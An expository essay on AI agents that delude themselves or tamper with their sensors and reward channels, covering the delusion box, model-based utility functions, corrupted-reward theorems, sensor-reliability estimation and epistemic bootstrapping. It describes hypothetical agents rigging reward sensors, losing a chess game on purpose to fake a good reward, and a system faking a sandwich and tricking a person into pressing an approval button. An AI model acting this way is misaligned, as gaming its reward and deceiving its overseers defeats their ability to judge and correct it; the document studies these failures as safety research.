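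Ring and Orseau place a *delusion box* between the world and the agent. The box applies a function *d* to each observation before the agent receives it. At first, *d* leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any program. Each action therefore consists of an ordinary action in the world and a program for the box. Ring and Orseau consider four agents that differ in what they value.

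The *reinforcement-learning agent* values a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observations. It can program the box to report a reward of 1 for ever. Let *p* be its probability that it has a delusion box, and *r* the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if a world without a box would always give full reward. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

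p > 1 / (2 − r)

If *r* is 0.8, this happens when the agent is about 83% sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as sure as it needs to be.

The *goal-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose the shortest series of observations that would satisfy the goal takes 3 steps, but actually reaching the goal takes 8. Using the box to produce those observations is then 2⁵, or 32, times as valuable, so the agent will use it even if it thinks there is only a 1 in 30 chance that the box exists.

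The *prediction-seeking agent* values correct predictions of its next observation. A complicated world takes a long time to learn, and the number of mistakes the agent makes while learning it is roughly −log₂ of the probability it first gave to that world. If it gave a probability of 1 in 1,000 to having a delusion box and 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to the exact world it is in, it will make about 10 mistakes while discovering the box and about 1,000 while learning the world. Once it has discovered the box, it can program it to produce a constant signal and predict that signal perfectly.

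The *knowledge-seeking agent* values ruling out as many possible environments as it can by some distant time. The delusion box doesn't help, because observations the agent writes itself are consistent with every environment that contains such a box, so they rule none of those environments out. To learn more, the agent has to let real observations through. Ring and Orseau conclude that it might try the box but will not use it consistently.

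To delude itself, the reinforcement-learning agent needs to change only its reward, so it can still observe the world accurately. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations of the world, so they lose accurate information about it.

Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems with proofs. For the knowledge-seeking agent, they argue about a version that already knows its true environment, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly. The agent's resistance comes from placing little value on observations that it has written itself. Its utility, like the other agents', depends on its history of actions and observations, not on outcomes.

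According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), an agent that seeks the most unpredictable observations gets distracted by random noise. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, puts a source of random signals next to the agent's starting point in a grid world. Two agents that seek unpredictability (information-theoretic surprise) stop exploring and watch the noise indefinitely. An agent that seeks changes in its own beliefs (Bayesian surprise) ignores the noise and explores normally.

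### Hibbard's reply

Most designers want an agent to do something more specific than learn. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes a method that could apply to many goals. The agent infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the modeled state of the world, including parts it can't currently see.

Hibbard gives an example from his own life. He can't see his dogs, but he believes they are in the kitchen and, since he can't hear them, that they are resting. He cares about their happiness and has to judge it from his mental model of the house, so he has a reason to avoid any delusion that would make this model inaccurate. He can still watch a film, because he knows it is fiction and doesn't use it to update his beliefs about the dogs.

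In Hibbard's formal version, *h* is the agent's history, and the model is the single program *q* that maximises P(h | q) × ρ(q), where ρ(q) is the program's prior probability. The utility of a history is an average over the hidden states that the model considers possible. If the goal depends on one yes-or-no fact, such as whether there is a sandwich, and success counts as 1, the formula reduces to

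u(h) = P(sandwich | h, q)

Suppose the informed sandwich-seeker uses this formula. If it cooks and the camera shows a sandwich, the utility is 0.76 / 0.77, or about 0.99. If it cooks and the camera shows no sandwich, the utility is 0.04 / 0.23, or about 0.17. The average of these utilities, weighted by how often each picture appears, is 0.8, the probability that cooking works. If the robot tapes over the camera, the utility is 0 whatever the picture shows.

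The robot also has a reason to keep its lens clear. Suppose it can make a second attempt at cooking, which subtracts 0.3 from its utility. If it can't see the result of the first attempt, a second adds only 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, to its chance of success, so it stops with an expected utility of 0.8. If it can see the result, it tries again only when the camera shows no sandwich, and its expected utility rises to about 0.88. An agent with an outcome-based goal may therefore clean a dirty lens or protect a camera from damage, even though its goal isn't about the camera.

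Hibbard acknowledges that the method has limits. He shows that it works in two simple environments, so he argues "by examples rather than a proof" that some broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. The designer must also write the goal before the agent has learned its model. A goal about a person's health, for instance, must describe that person in a way that will match something in the finished model. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps searching. The designer cannot define such a goal for an environment they know nothing about. Hibbard thinks the method should still work for agents designed to act in the physical world.

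Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, acknowledges that the method requires an accurate model of the environment, but argues that agents with inaccurate models will fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

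This reply is only partly convincing, because an agent's model can be accurate about almost everything except its own sensors. The naive sandwich-seeker knows exactly how often cooking works, and it correctly predicts what its camera will show after either plan. A test that checked only those predictions would therefore not reveal its mistake about the tape.

### What the agent has to get right

Everitt and Hutter, whose self-delusion function follows the delusion box, give a short proof of the central idea in Hibbard's argument. As before, they split the state of the world into the condition of the sensor and everything else, š. If the utility function *u* depends only on š, Everitt and Hutter show that the value of an action *a* is

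V(a) = Σ B(š | a) × u(š)

where B is the agent's probability for each condition of the rest of the world. The condition of the sensor has dropped out of the formula, so the agent gains nothing from a false reading as such.

A goal can concern the state of the world and still fail this requirement, because the sensor is part of the world. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a utility function equal to the reward that the sensor reports. An agent with this function gets the most utility when it has rigged the sensor. To protect against tampering, an outcome-based goal has to concern something other than the sensor, such as the sandwich or the position on a chessboard.

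The theorem also leaves open whether B is correct. The naive sandwich-seeker satisfies the theorem's condition because its utility depends only on whether there is a sandwich. But its B assigns a probability of 1 to a sandwich after taping, so it tapes and deceives itself without intending to. An outcome-based goal therefore keeps an agent from fooling its own sensors only if the agent's observation model is accurate about tampering.

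*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* examines a version of Hibbard's method in which the reward depends on the agent's belief state. In practice, the reward function must interpret the belief state correctly, and the belief state must track what matters for the task. This is feasible in the grid world because the agent's view starts out clear, and an attempt to add a fifth fake diamond removes all the fakes. A model that learns to predict future observations therefore predicts better if it keeps track of where the real diamonds are. If the fakes hid the real diamonds permanently, the model could predict every later observation without tracking the real ones.

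An agent that has to learn its goal from rewards faces a further difficulty, because tampering can change what it believes its goal to be. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, a chess-playing agent can either reach a neutral position or lose. It thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that losing is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 either way. Given these beliefs, losing has an expected value of −1/3, so the agent should choose the neutral position. But if it loses and rigs its reward sensor to report 1, it will take the report as proof that losing is good. It therefore expects this plan to have a value of 1 and loses on purpose.

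Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to let the agent take an action only if the probabilities it assigns to the possible rewards match those implied by its beliefs about the goal. In the chess example, those beliefs imply a 1/3 probability that losing earns a reward of 1, but the rigged sensor would report 1 with certainty, so the rule forbids rigging it. In their toy world, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, an agent bound by the rule could choose only states with a working sensor.

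The remedy requires the designer to make the agent's beliefs about rewards and goals consistent, but not to list every way of tampering. In the experiment, the method relied on two states in which the sensor was known to work. The theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

The better an agent's honest options are, the less accurate its observation model needs to be. Suppose the robot assigns probability *q* to taping making a real sandwich, and the remaining probability to the tape only fooling the camera. Taping then has a value of *q*, so if cooking works 80% of the time, the robot cooks as long as *q* is below 0.8. If cooking worked only 30% of the time, the robot would tape whenever *q* was above 0.3. Hibbard's agent, by contrast, uses only its most probable model. Once *q* passed 0.5, it would treat taping as certain to work, and it would tape even if cooking worked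 80% of the time.

More practice with the tape would not lower *q*, because the camera shows a sandwich 95% of the time after taping under both hypotheses. The robot needs other evidence about how far to trust its camera.

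## Estimating a sensor's reliability without seeing the world directly

The calculations so far have relied on given figures, such as 95%, for how often a sensor is right. An engineer can get such a figure in a laboratory by comparing a thermometer with a better one and counting its mistakes. A program running in somebody's house can't do this, because it has only its readings and a record of its own actions, not the true temperatures. A second thermometer wouldn't provide them, since its reliability is also unknown.

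### Three explanations for the same readings

Suppose the heater is either on or off all night, and the state of the room in the morning depends only on that. The thermometer reads "warm" on 74% of mornings after the heater has been on and on 26% of mornings after it has been off. At least three pairs of transition model and observation model fit these figures:

| | Room is warm after a night with the heater on | Room is warm after a night with it off | Thermometer is right |
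|---|---|---|---|
| Weak heater, perfect thermometer | 74% | 26% | 100% |
| Strong heater, mediocre thermometer | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| Heater that cools the room, thermometer that is usually wrong | 10% | 90% | 20% |

In the second row, for example, the thermometer reads "warm" after heating with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Readings on different mornings are independent in all three cases, so the three explanations give the same probability to every possible run of readings, whatever the program does with the heater. Neither more data nor experiments with the heater can distinguish them. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data would determine its value under the stated assumptions. The thermometer's accuracy is not identifiable here, which matters because, to keep the room warm, the program should turn the heater on in the first two cases but leave it off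 in the third.

If the program already knew that the heater warms the room 90% of the time, it could solve 0.74 = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) and find that the thermometer's accuracy *p* is 80%. But it doesn't know the 90% figure if it learned about the heater from this thermometer.

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) treats the problem in general. Its title refers to a thought experiment in which a computer feeds signals to a brain in a vat, and the brain may be unable to tell that it isn't in an ordinary body. Rosas and colleagues define an agent's *interface* as the probability of every sequence of observations and rewards, given every sequence of actions. They define a world-model as any hidden process that generates the interface without letting future actions affect the past. Many different processes can generate the same interface, and an agent can't tell them apart however intelligent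 it is.

They also prove that such a model always exists, because the hidden state can be the complete history of actions and observations. They compare this model to Funes, a character in a Borges story who cannot forget anything. For the heater program, it would be a growing list of heater settings and thermometer readings, with a probability for the next reading. It would predict the readings perfectly without representing the room.

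Rosas and colleagues write for designers who test AI agents in simulated worlds. The choice of models helps these designers because they can pick one that takes little compute to run, but it is a problem for an agent whose goal concerns the room. A preference for simple models would rule out the growing list, but it might also favour the perfect thermometer in the first row of the table, only because a thermometer that never errs is simpler to describe.

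### Working out three accuracies from agreement alone

An agent can do better if it has three sensors and can make two assumptions about their errors. The first is that the errors are independent given the outcome, so a mistake by one thermometer doesn't make another more likely to be wrong. The second is that each thermometer is as likely to be wrong in a warm room as in a cold one.

Write *s* = +1 for a warm room and *s* = −1 for a cold one, and code the readings in the same way. Let eᵢ be +1 when thermometer *i* is right and −1 when it is wrong. Its reading is then rᵢ = s × eᵢ. Multiplying two readings from the same morning gives

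r₁r₂ = s² × e₁e₂ = e₁e₂

because s² is always 1. The unknown state of the room has dropped out. The product is +1 when the thermometers agree and −1 when they disagree, so the program can average it over many mornings without knowing what the room was like on any of them.

If thermometer *i* is right with probability pᵢ, the average of eᵢ is cᵢ = pᵢ − (1 − pᵢ) = 2pᵢ − 1. This is 1 for a perfect thermometer and 0 for one that is right half the time. Under the two assumptions, the average of r₁r₂ is c₁c₂, and likewise for the other pairs.

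Suppose the first two thermometers agree on 74% of mornings, the first and third on 70%, and the second and third on 65%. The average products are then

c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.40, c₂c₃ = 0.30

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives c₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64. If c₁ is positive, it is 0.8, so c₂ = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and c₃ = 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5. Since pᵢ = (1 + cᵢ) / 2, the thermometers are right 90%, 80% and 75% of the time. With only two thermometers, the program could work out only that c₁c₂ is 0.48, which fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, 74% and 100%, or many other pairs.

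Because the program can't see the room, it needs four or five times as many mornings to estimate a sensor's reliability as precisely as an engineer who could see the room and count mistakes directly. After 100 mornings, the standard error of the program's 90% estimate is about 6 percentage points, while the engineer's would be 3.

The equations have a second solution. If all three values of *c* change sign, every product stays the same, so the thermometers could be right 10%, 20% and 25% of the time, with warm and cold mornings swapped. The program needs other information to rule this out, such as that most of the thermometers are better than chance.

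### Shared errors look like accuracy

If the errors are not independent, the method can give badly wrong answers without any sign of trouble. Suppose all three thermometers are right 75% of the time, so each *c* is 0.5, but the first two always make the same mistakes. They agree every morning, and each agrees with the third as often as it would if their errors were independent. The average product is 1 for the first two and 0.25 for each of the other pairs. The calculation gives c₁² = 1 × 0.25 / 0.25 = 1, so the first two thermometers appear perfect. The third, which is equally accurate, gets an estimated accuracy of 62.5%.

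Weaker dependence between the errors distorts the estimates correspondingly less. If the first two agreed on 75% of mornings, instead of the 62.5% expected from independent errors, the estimates would be 85% for each of them and 68% for the third. With three equations and three unknowns, there is no extra equation that could reveal the mistake.

A fourth thermometer supplies a check. If all the errors are independent, then

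(c₁c₂) × (c₃c₄) = (c₁c₃) × (c₂c₄)

because both sides contain the same four factors. With a fourth independent thermometer of 75% accuracy, the identical pair would give 0.25 on the left and 0.0625 on the right, so the program would know that at least one assumption was false.

Even this check fails if every sensor depends on the same wrong thing. Suppose all four thermometers hang on an outside wall and respond to sunlight on the wall instead of the room's temperature. Given the sunlight, their errors are independent, so the equations balance. But the program has calculated how accurately the thermometers detect sunlight, and it can't calculate from the agreement rates how often a sunny wall coincides with a warm room.

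*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) studies models of this kind, in which hidden causes stand between the truth and groups of classifiers (programs that sort items into categories). The paper notes that such models are in general not identifiable. For example, if only one classifier depends on a hidden cause, the data can't show how much of its error comes from that cause and how much from the classifier itself. The paper's algorithms are therefore designed only to find groups of strongly dependent classifiers and combine their answers sensibly.

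### Using time in place of extra sensors

An agent with one thermometer can sometimes use successive readings in place of extra sensors. Suppose the room is warm half the time and keeps its state from one reading to the next with probability 0.9. The average product of two successive states is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and for states two readings apart it is 0.8², or 0.64. If the thermometer is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent from one reading to the next, *c* is 0.9, and the average product of two readings is *c*², or 0.81, times the average product of the matching states. The average is therefore 0.648 for successive readings and 0.518 for readings two apart.

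The program has only 0.648 and 0.518 to work with. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.8, which is the room's persistence, and dividing 0.648 by 0.8 gives c² = 0.81. The thermometer is therefore right either 95% or 5% of the time. The method would not have worked in the earlier heater example, because the room's state one morning did not depend on its state the morning before.

The method also fails if the thermometer's errors persist. Readings that occasionally switch between warm and cold could come from a perfect thermometer in a room that changes, or from a room that is always warm and a thermometer that switches between right and wrong. This is a serious limitation because stuck and drifting sensors make persistent errors. To tell the two explanations apart, the program would need to know beforehand how long the room usually stays in one state and how long a fault usually lasts.

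### Dawid and Skene's method

Real sensors are often more likely to be wrong in one direction than the other. A smoke alarm might detect 99% of fires but go off when someone makes toast. Its *sensitivity* is the probability that it sounds when there is a fire, and its *specificity* is the probability that it stays silent when there isn't. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates both for each of several observers without access to the truth. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers, and their method has since become widely used in crowdsourcing, where many people label the same images or texts.

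The model gives each observer a *confusion matrix*, a table of the probability of each answer for each true category. This is an observation model under another name. The truth is a hidden category, so statisticians class this as a *latent-class model*, and its central assumption is again that the observers' answers are independent given the truth. The standard way to fit it is the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm:

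1. Make a first guess at the true category of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and count how often each observer gives each answer, which provides a first estimate of every confusion matrix and of how common each category is.
3. Use these estimates and Bayes' rule to calculate a probability for the true category of each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities as fractional counts, until the estimates settle.

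Suppose the estimates for the three thermometers have reached 90%, 80% and 75%, with warm and cold rooms equally common. One morning, the first reads "warm" and the other two read "cold". The odds of a warm room are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 0.75, so the probability is 43%. The algorithm now counts this morning as 43% warm, where the majority vote had counted it as cold, and this makes the first thermometer look more accurate than it did at the start.

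With two categories and three observers, there are seven unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each observer, and the frequency of one category. The observers' answers can combine in eight ways, and because the frequencies of these combinations must sum to 1, only seven are independent. Three observers are therefore just enough. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proves that if three classifiers make independent errors on a sample, and every combination of answers occurs at least once, the equations have exactly two solutions: the true one and the same solution with the categories exchanged, as in the simpler case. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) gives explicit formulas for the solution, which need no starting guess.

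EM guarantees only a *local maximum*, a set of estimates that small changes can't improve, so a bad starting guess can lead it to a wrong answer or to the mirror image. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) reduces the difficulty by showing that, if errors are independent, the problem comes down to estimating one number, the imbalance between the categories. With the ±1 coding, the covariance of two observers' answers is

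(1 − b²) × (ψ₁ + η₁ − 1) × (ψ₂ + η₂ − 1)

where ψ is sensitivity, η is specificity and *b* is the probability of one category minus that of the other. The covariances therefore rank the observers by ψ + η even before anyone knows *b*.

Researchers have applied the method to machines as well as people. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) uses it to rate several models that look for seizures in newborn babies and to combine them into a consensus. *Crowdsourcing Without People* (2025) applies it to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups. The algorithms all receive the same data, and the paper acknowledges that their errors are not strictly independent. It addresses this by choosing algorithms that make different assumptions about the data. It also notes that naïve Bayes classifiers often work well even though the independence they assume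 rarely holds.

That comparison is more reassuring about whether the categories are right than about how reliable the observers are. If three thermometers share some of their errors, the program may still be right about the room on most mornings, but it will overestimate its chance of being right. An agent that uses its reliability estimates to look for faults needs those estimates to be correct.

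### The corrupted-reward theorem

The same obstacle arises for an agent that learns its goal from a reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that discovers its reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. From the reward signal alone, the robot can't tell whether the shower is really that good or the sensor is broken.

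In their model, each state *s* has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. A corruption function C_s converts it into the observed reward

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

C_s plays the same role as Everitt and Hutter's self-delusion function. In the shower, it turns every reward into 1. The *regret* of a policy π in an environment is the difference between the expected total true reward that an agent that knew the environment could get and the expected total that π gets. For a class of environments *M*, the regret of π is its highest regret in any environment in the class.

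Everitt and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let the possible rewards be evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and let *M* allow every true reward function and every corruption function. For any policy π, starting state s₀ and time *t*,

Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ × max Reg(M, π̌, s₀, t)

where the maximum is over all policies π̌. In other words, no agent can cut the worst-case regret to less than half that of the worst possible agent.

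The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. If the first has true reward Ṙ(s) and corruption function C_s(x), the second has true reward 1 − Ṙ(s) and corruption function C_s(1 − x). The two reversals cancel, so the observed rewards are identical and any agent behaves the same way in both. But it misses in one whatever true reward it gains in the other. Suppose the robot has 100 steps to divide between the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, and the kitchen, where it observes 0. In one environment these rewards are true, and in the other they are reversed. If the robot spends *n* steps in the shower, its regret is 100 − *n* in the first environment and *n* in the second. The larger is at least 50, while the worst possible agent has a regret of 100.

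The theorem allows any corruption, so an agent has no connection between observed and true reward to learn. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the result unsurprising. Their next result is more troubling because it holds even when corruption is limited. In some classes of environments, a Bayesian agent has nearly the worst possible regret even if it knows that only a few states can be corrupt and that high rewards are common and easy to reach. This is true even of an agent that tries to maximise true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence.

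The argument needs only two corrupt states. Once the agent has visited every state, it will settle in the one it prefers. In another environment with the same observed rewards, that state has the lowest true reward, and the state that looked worst has the highest. With ten risky states, the agent loses 0.9 of a possible reward of 1 at nearly every step, forever. Like the first theorem, this result concerns the worst case, so an agent whose prior rightly makes such an environment improbable will do well on average.

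### Observing a state from somewhere else

Everitt and colleagues argue that false rewards are hard to detect in ordinary reinforcement learning because an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. In their example, a robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. The robot can check the shower's reward only while standing there, so it never gets a reading that contradicts the false one.

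With *decoupled* feedback, the agent can learn the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, a person might evaluate a recording of the robot in the shower while the robot is in the hall. The agent might also learn from stories about situations it isn't in, or from watching an expert who avoids certain states.

The smallest example has two states, A and B, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state corrupts the observations made there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes A's reward only in A and B's only in B. If it observes 0 in A and 1 in B, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, or 0 and 0 if B is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if A is corrupt. With decoupled feedback, it can observe both rewards from either state. If it observes 0 for A and 1 for B from both states, those must be the true rewards, because any other pair would require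 both states to be corrupt.

The general theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and that at most *q* of the risky states are corrupt. The agent can then learn every true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states. With more than 2*q* states, the corrupt ones are always a minority, so a majority vote gives the right answer. For *q* = 1, a majority vote is guaranteed to work with three states, though two were enough in the small example because they happened to agree.

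Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, this result doesn't require errors to be independent. The corrupt places could coordinate their false reports and still lose the vote. But the result does require a limit on how many places are corrupt, and the agent can't learn that limit from its observations. Everitt and colleagues point out that without the limit the impossibility result applies again, because the agent couldn't distinguish an honest world from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. They also assume that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state it is asking about. That assumption would fail for a human evaluator who misjudges showers, because the evaluator would misjudge them wherever the agent was.

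### The driver and the fuel gauge

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel published a case that illustrates a version of this obstacle. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no reason to think that it is reliable or that it isn't. One day it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right that time. She does the same every day, whatever the reading, and after many days she infers from this perfect record that the gauge is reliable.

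Roxanne's reasoning is clearly flawed, since she has never checked the gauge against anything else. Philosophers call her procedure *bootstrapping*. Vogel used it against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Since the gauge is in fact reliable, her belief about the fuel is justified each day under a simple version of reliabilism, and her conclusion that the gauge is reliable seems to follow by ordinary reasoning.

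Stewart Cohen's problem of *easy knowledge* is closely related. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) recounts a case in which Cohen's son wants a red table and worries that the one in the shop is a white table under red lights. Cohen replies that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights. The logic is valid, but it should not reassure the boy.

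Suppose that 20% of the tables in such shops are red, 1% are white under red lights, and the rest don't look red. The red tables and the white ones under red lights are all certain to look red. When the boy sees that a table looks red, the probability of a trick therefore rises from 1% to 0.01 / 0.21, or nearly 5%, even though this observation was meant to rule the trick out.

Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* identifies one general fault in bootstrapping. Roxanne knows before she starts that nothing she reads will count against the gauge, because she will judge every reading to be correct. Yet if the gauge is reliable, the procedure is supposed to support the conclusion that it is. Titelbaum calls this a "no-lose investigation" and argues that no correct theory of justification allows one, except in special cases such as memory loss. He compares it to a king who wants to know whether a jester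 is a ladies' man, and orders him to tell true stories of his conquests if he is and to invent convincing ones if he isn't. The king will hear such stories either way, so he can't learn from them whether the jester is a ladies' man.

### When a reading tells a Bayesian agent nothing

Bayes' rule makes no-lose investigations impossible. Before an agent takes a reading, the average of the probabilities it might end up with, weighted by how likely each reading is, equals the probability it has now:

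Σ P(o) × P(reliable | o) = P(reliable)

If no reading can lower the probability that the gauge is reliable, no reading can raise it. A reading that is equally likely from a reliable and an unreliable gauge has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds that the gauge is reliable.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that Roxanne's fuel gauge is always right and a 50% chance that it reads "full" or "empty" at random. Titelbaum adds a brother who uses the car each night and leaves the tank full or empty with equal probability, so that Roxanne can't predict the level. Either kind of gauge would then read "full" half the time, so the probability that hers is reliable stays at 50% however many readings she takes.

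Each reading tells her something about the fuel. After reading "full", she should give a full tank a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Her mistake is to treat this conclusion as a second observation. With a reliable gauge, a full tank and a "full" reading would occur together half the time, and with a random gauge, a quarter of the time. If she had observed both, the odds that the gauge is reliable would double. If she doubled them every day for ten days, she would reach odds of 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%, without having learned anything about the gauge.

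The same figures show where her reasoning fails. The probability that the gauge is right is 0.75 on any given day but only slightly above 0.5 for all ten days, because a random gauge would almost certainly make a mistake. If she knew that it had a perfect record, she could reasonably conclude that it was reliable. But she doesn't know this, and the probability of a perfect record is never much higher than her initial probability that the gauge is reliable.

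The gauge's readings can be evidence about its reliability if she has other information about the tank. If she filled it herself last night, a reliable gauge must read "full" and a random one does so half the time, so a "full" reading legitimately doubles the odds that the gauge is reliable. She could also check the gauge against a dipstick that she knows is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the gauge's. The dipstick should agree with a reliable gauge 90% of the time and with a random one 50% of the time, so nine agreements in ten checks would raise the probability that the gauge is reliable from 50% to about 98%. Titelbaum complains that writers on bootstrapping say very little about what makes such a check "independent". Here the word means exactly what it meant in the three-thermometer calculation.

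Asking a source about its own reliability can provide a little evidence. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, imagines a visitor to an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. The visitor asks an islander whether he is a knight, and he says yes. Knights and knaves would both always say yes, while a fool would say yes half the time. If the three types are equally common, the answer raises the probability that he is a knight from 33% to 40%, but it does the same for the mirror-image solution, that he is a knave.

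### How much trust has to come first

*Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (Cohen, 2010) presents the underlying problem as a dilemma. It seems that we can't trust our senses unless we already have reason to think them reliable. But it also seems that only our senses could give us such a reason, since their reliability is a fact about the world. If both are true, nobody is ever justified in believing what they see.

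One solution is to let people trust their senses without prior support, as long as they have no reason for doubt. John Pollock developed this view, and Jim Pryor revived it under the name *dogmatism*. Its defenders have to explain why bootstrapping is illegitimate. Vogel proposes that no rule of reasoning can support a belief in its own reliability. Cohen objects that this blocks too much. If "it looks red, so it is red" can't contribute to the conclusion that colour vision is reliable, the rule must already fail when it is first used to conclude that something is red, and dogmatists wanted to keep that use.

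Jonathan Weisberg proposes that a conclusion gets no support from intermediate steps if the original premises didn't support it. This is close to the Bayesian diagnosis, because the readings alone don't support the conclusion that the gauge is reliable. Cohen replies that the proposal has an odd consequence for someone who holds beliefs outright, because they could know that a card looks red and is red without knowing that its apparent colour matches its real one. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that Weisberg rejects too much reasoning like Roxanne's and that more modest restrictions would block hers.

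The alternative is to require some reason to think a source reliable before trusting it. Cohen states such a principle, quoted in *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*: a source can give someone knowledge only if they know it is reliable. Barnett defends a version for justified belief and argues that it explains why Roxanne's procedure is wrong from the first day. The reason to trust a source has to come from somewhere, and some philosophers hold that we have it *a priori*, without needing evidence from experience. James Van Cleve argues that any theory that rules out bootstrapping will end in scepticism, so we may have to accept some bootstrapping. Accepting it is tempting because, as *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) points out, it is hard to say why we shouldn't use a legitimate way of forming beliefs to certify its own reliability.

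A Bayesian agent can avoid bootstrapping without falling into scepticism, but only because its prior already puts some trust in its sensors. Suppose the program has worked out that its three thermometers are right either 90%, 80% and 75% of the time or 10%, 20% and 25% of the time. Warm and cold rooms are equally common, and the program gives the first set a probability of 60%. If all three thermometers read "warm", the room is warm with probability 0.99 under the first set and 0.01 under the second, so the overall probability is just under 60%. A hundred more thermometers with the same ambiguity could not raise it above 60%. If the program had tried to be neutral by starting at 50%, its probability that the room is warm would stay at 50% whatever the thermometers read.

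Confidence in one belief can raise confidence in another. Suppose the program is also 95% sure, on separate grounds, that the heater warms the room rather than cools it, and it finds that "warm" readings are more common when the heater is on. Either the thermometers are the right way round and the heater warms the room, which had a prior probability of 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, or the thermometers are backwards and the heater cools the room, which had a prior probability of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The probability that the thermometers are the right way round therefore rises from 60% to 97%. If the program had started out 50% sure of each belief, the same finding would have left that probability at 50%.

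A machine's initial trust in its thermometer can come from its designer, who can test the thermometer against a reference before installing it. The program can then start with a well-founded prior, and its later estimates depend on how accurately it models what may have happened to the thermometer since the test.

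## False surroundings that predict the same observations

Suppose that, after the designer has tested the thermometer, an intruder replaces it with a small computer. The computer contains a copy of the heater program's model and generates random readings with the probabilities that the model assigns to them. After a night without heating, it displays "warm" 14% of the time and "cold" 86% of the time, whatever the room's temperature.

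No mismatch detector will respond to this device. The program's average surprise stays at its expected value, and a CUSUM stays close to zero. A cruder fake that always displayed "cold" would eventually be detected because it would produce too little surprise, but this one also reproduces the ordinary errors.

If a fake environment gives every sequence of observations the same probability as the real world does, whatever the agent does, then the agent cannot tell from its observations which of the two it is in. Few fakes are this good, because most would fail if the agent did something their maker had not prepared for.

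### A real sandwich, a picture and a delusion box

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues consider how to give a learning system the outcome-based goal of getting a sandwich into a room. The system has a camera and a scale, and a person presses a button when there is food in the room. These signals do not fully specify the goal, because a good enough imitation would produce the same signals. Designers could add sensors that are harder to fool, but Taylor and colleagues doubt this would work for long against a highly capable system.

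They start instead from the system's learned world-model. The designer picks out one state, G, in which there is certainly a sandwich, for example by having a person bring one in and noting which state the system thinks the world is in. A function φ then reduces every state to a short list of numbers, called features. The utility of a state S is

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

or minus the distance between its features and those of G. Whether this works depends on φ, which Taylor and colleagues examine using three states:

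- In state A, the system has put a real sandwich in the room.
- In state B, it has put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button.
- In state C, it has unplugged the camera and the scale and connected itself to a delusion box, which supplies a virtual world with a sandwich in it.

A and B give the same observations at first, but not after every action. If the system moves the camera, a real sandwich still looks like a sandwich, while the picture turns out to be a sheet of paper. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest choosing φ so that a simple function of φ(S) predicts future observations well. If A and B had the same features, that function would make the same predictions for both, and some would be wrong. The system needs to have learned what moving a camera reveals, but it doesn't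 have to move the camera in state B to tell the difference.

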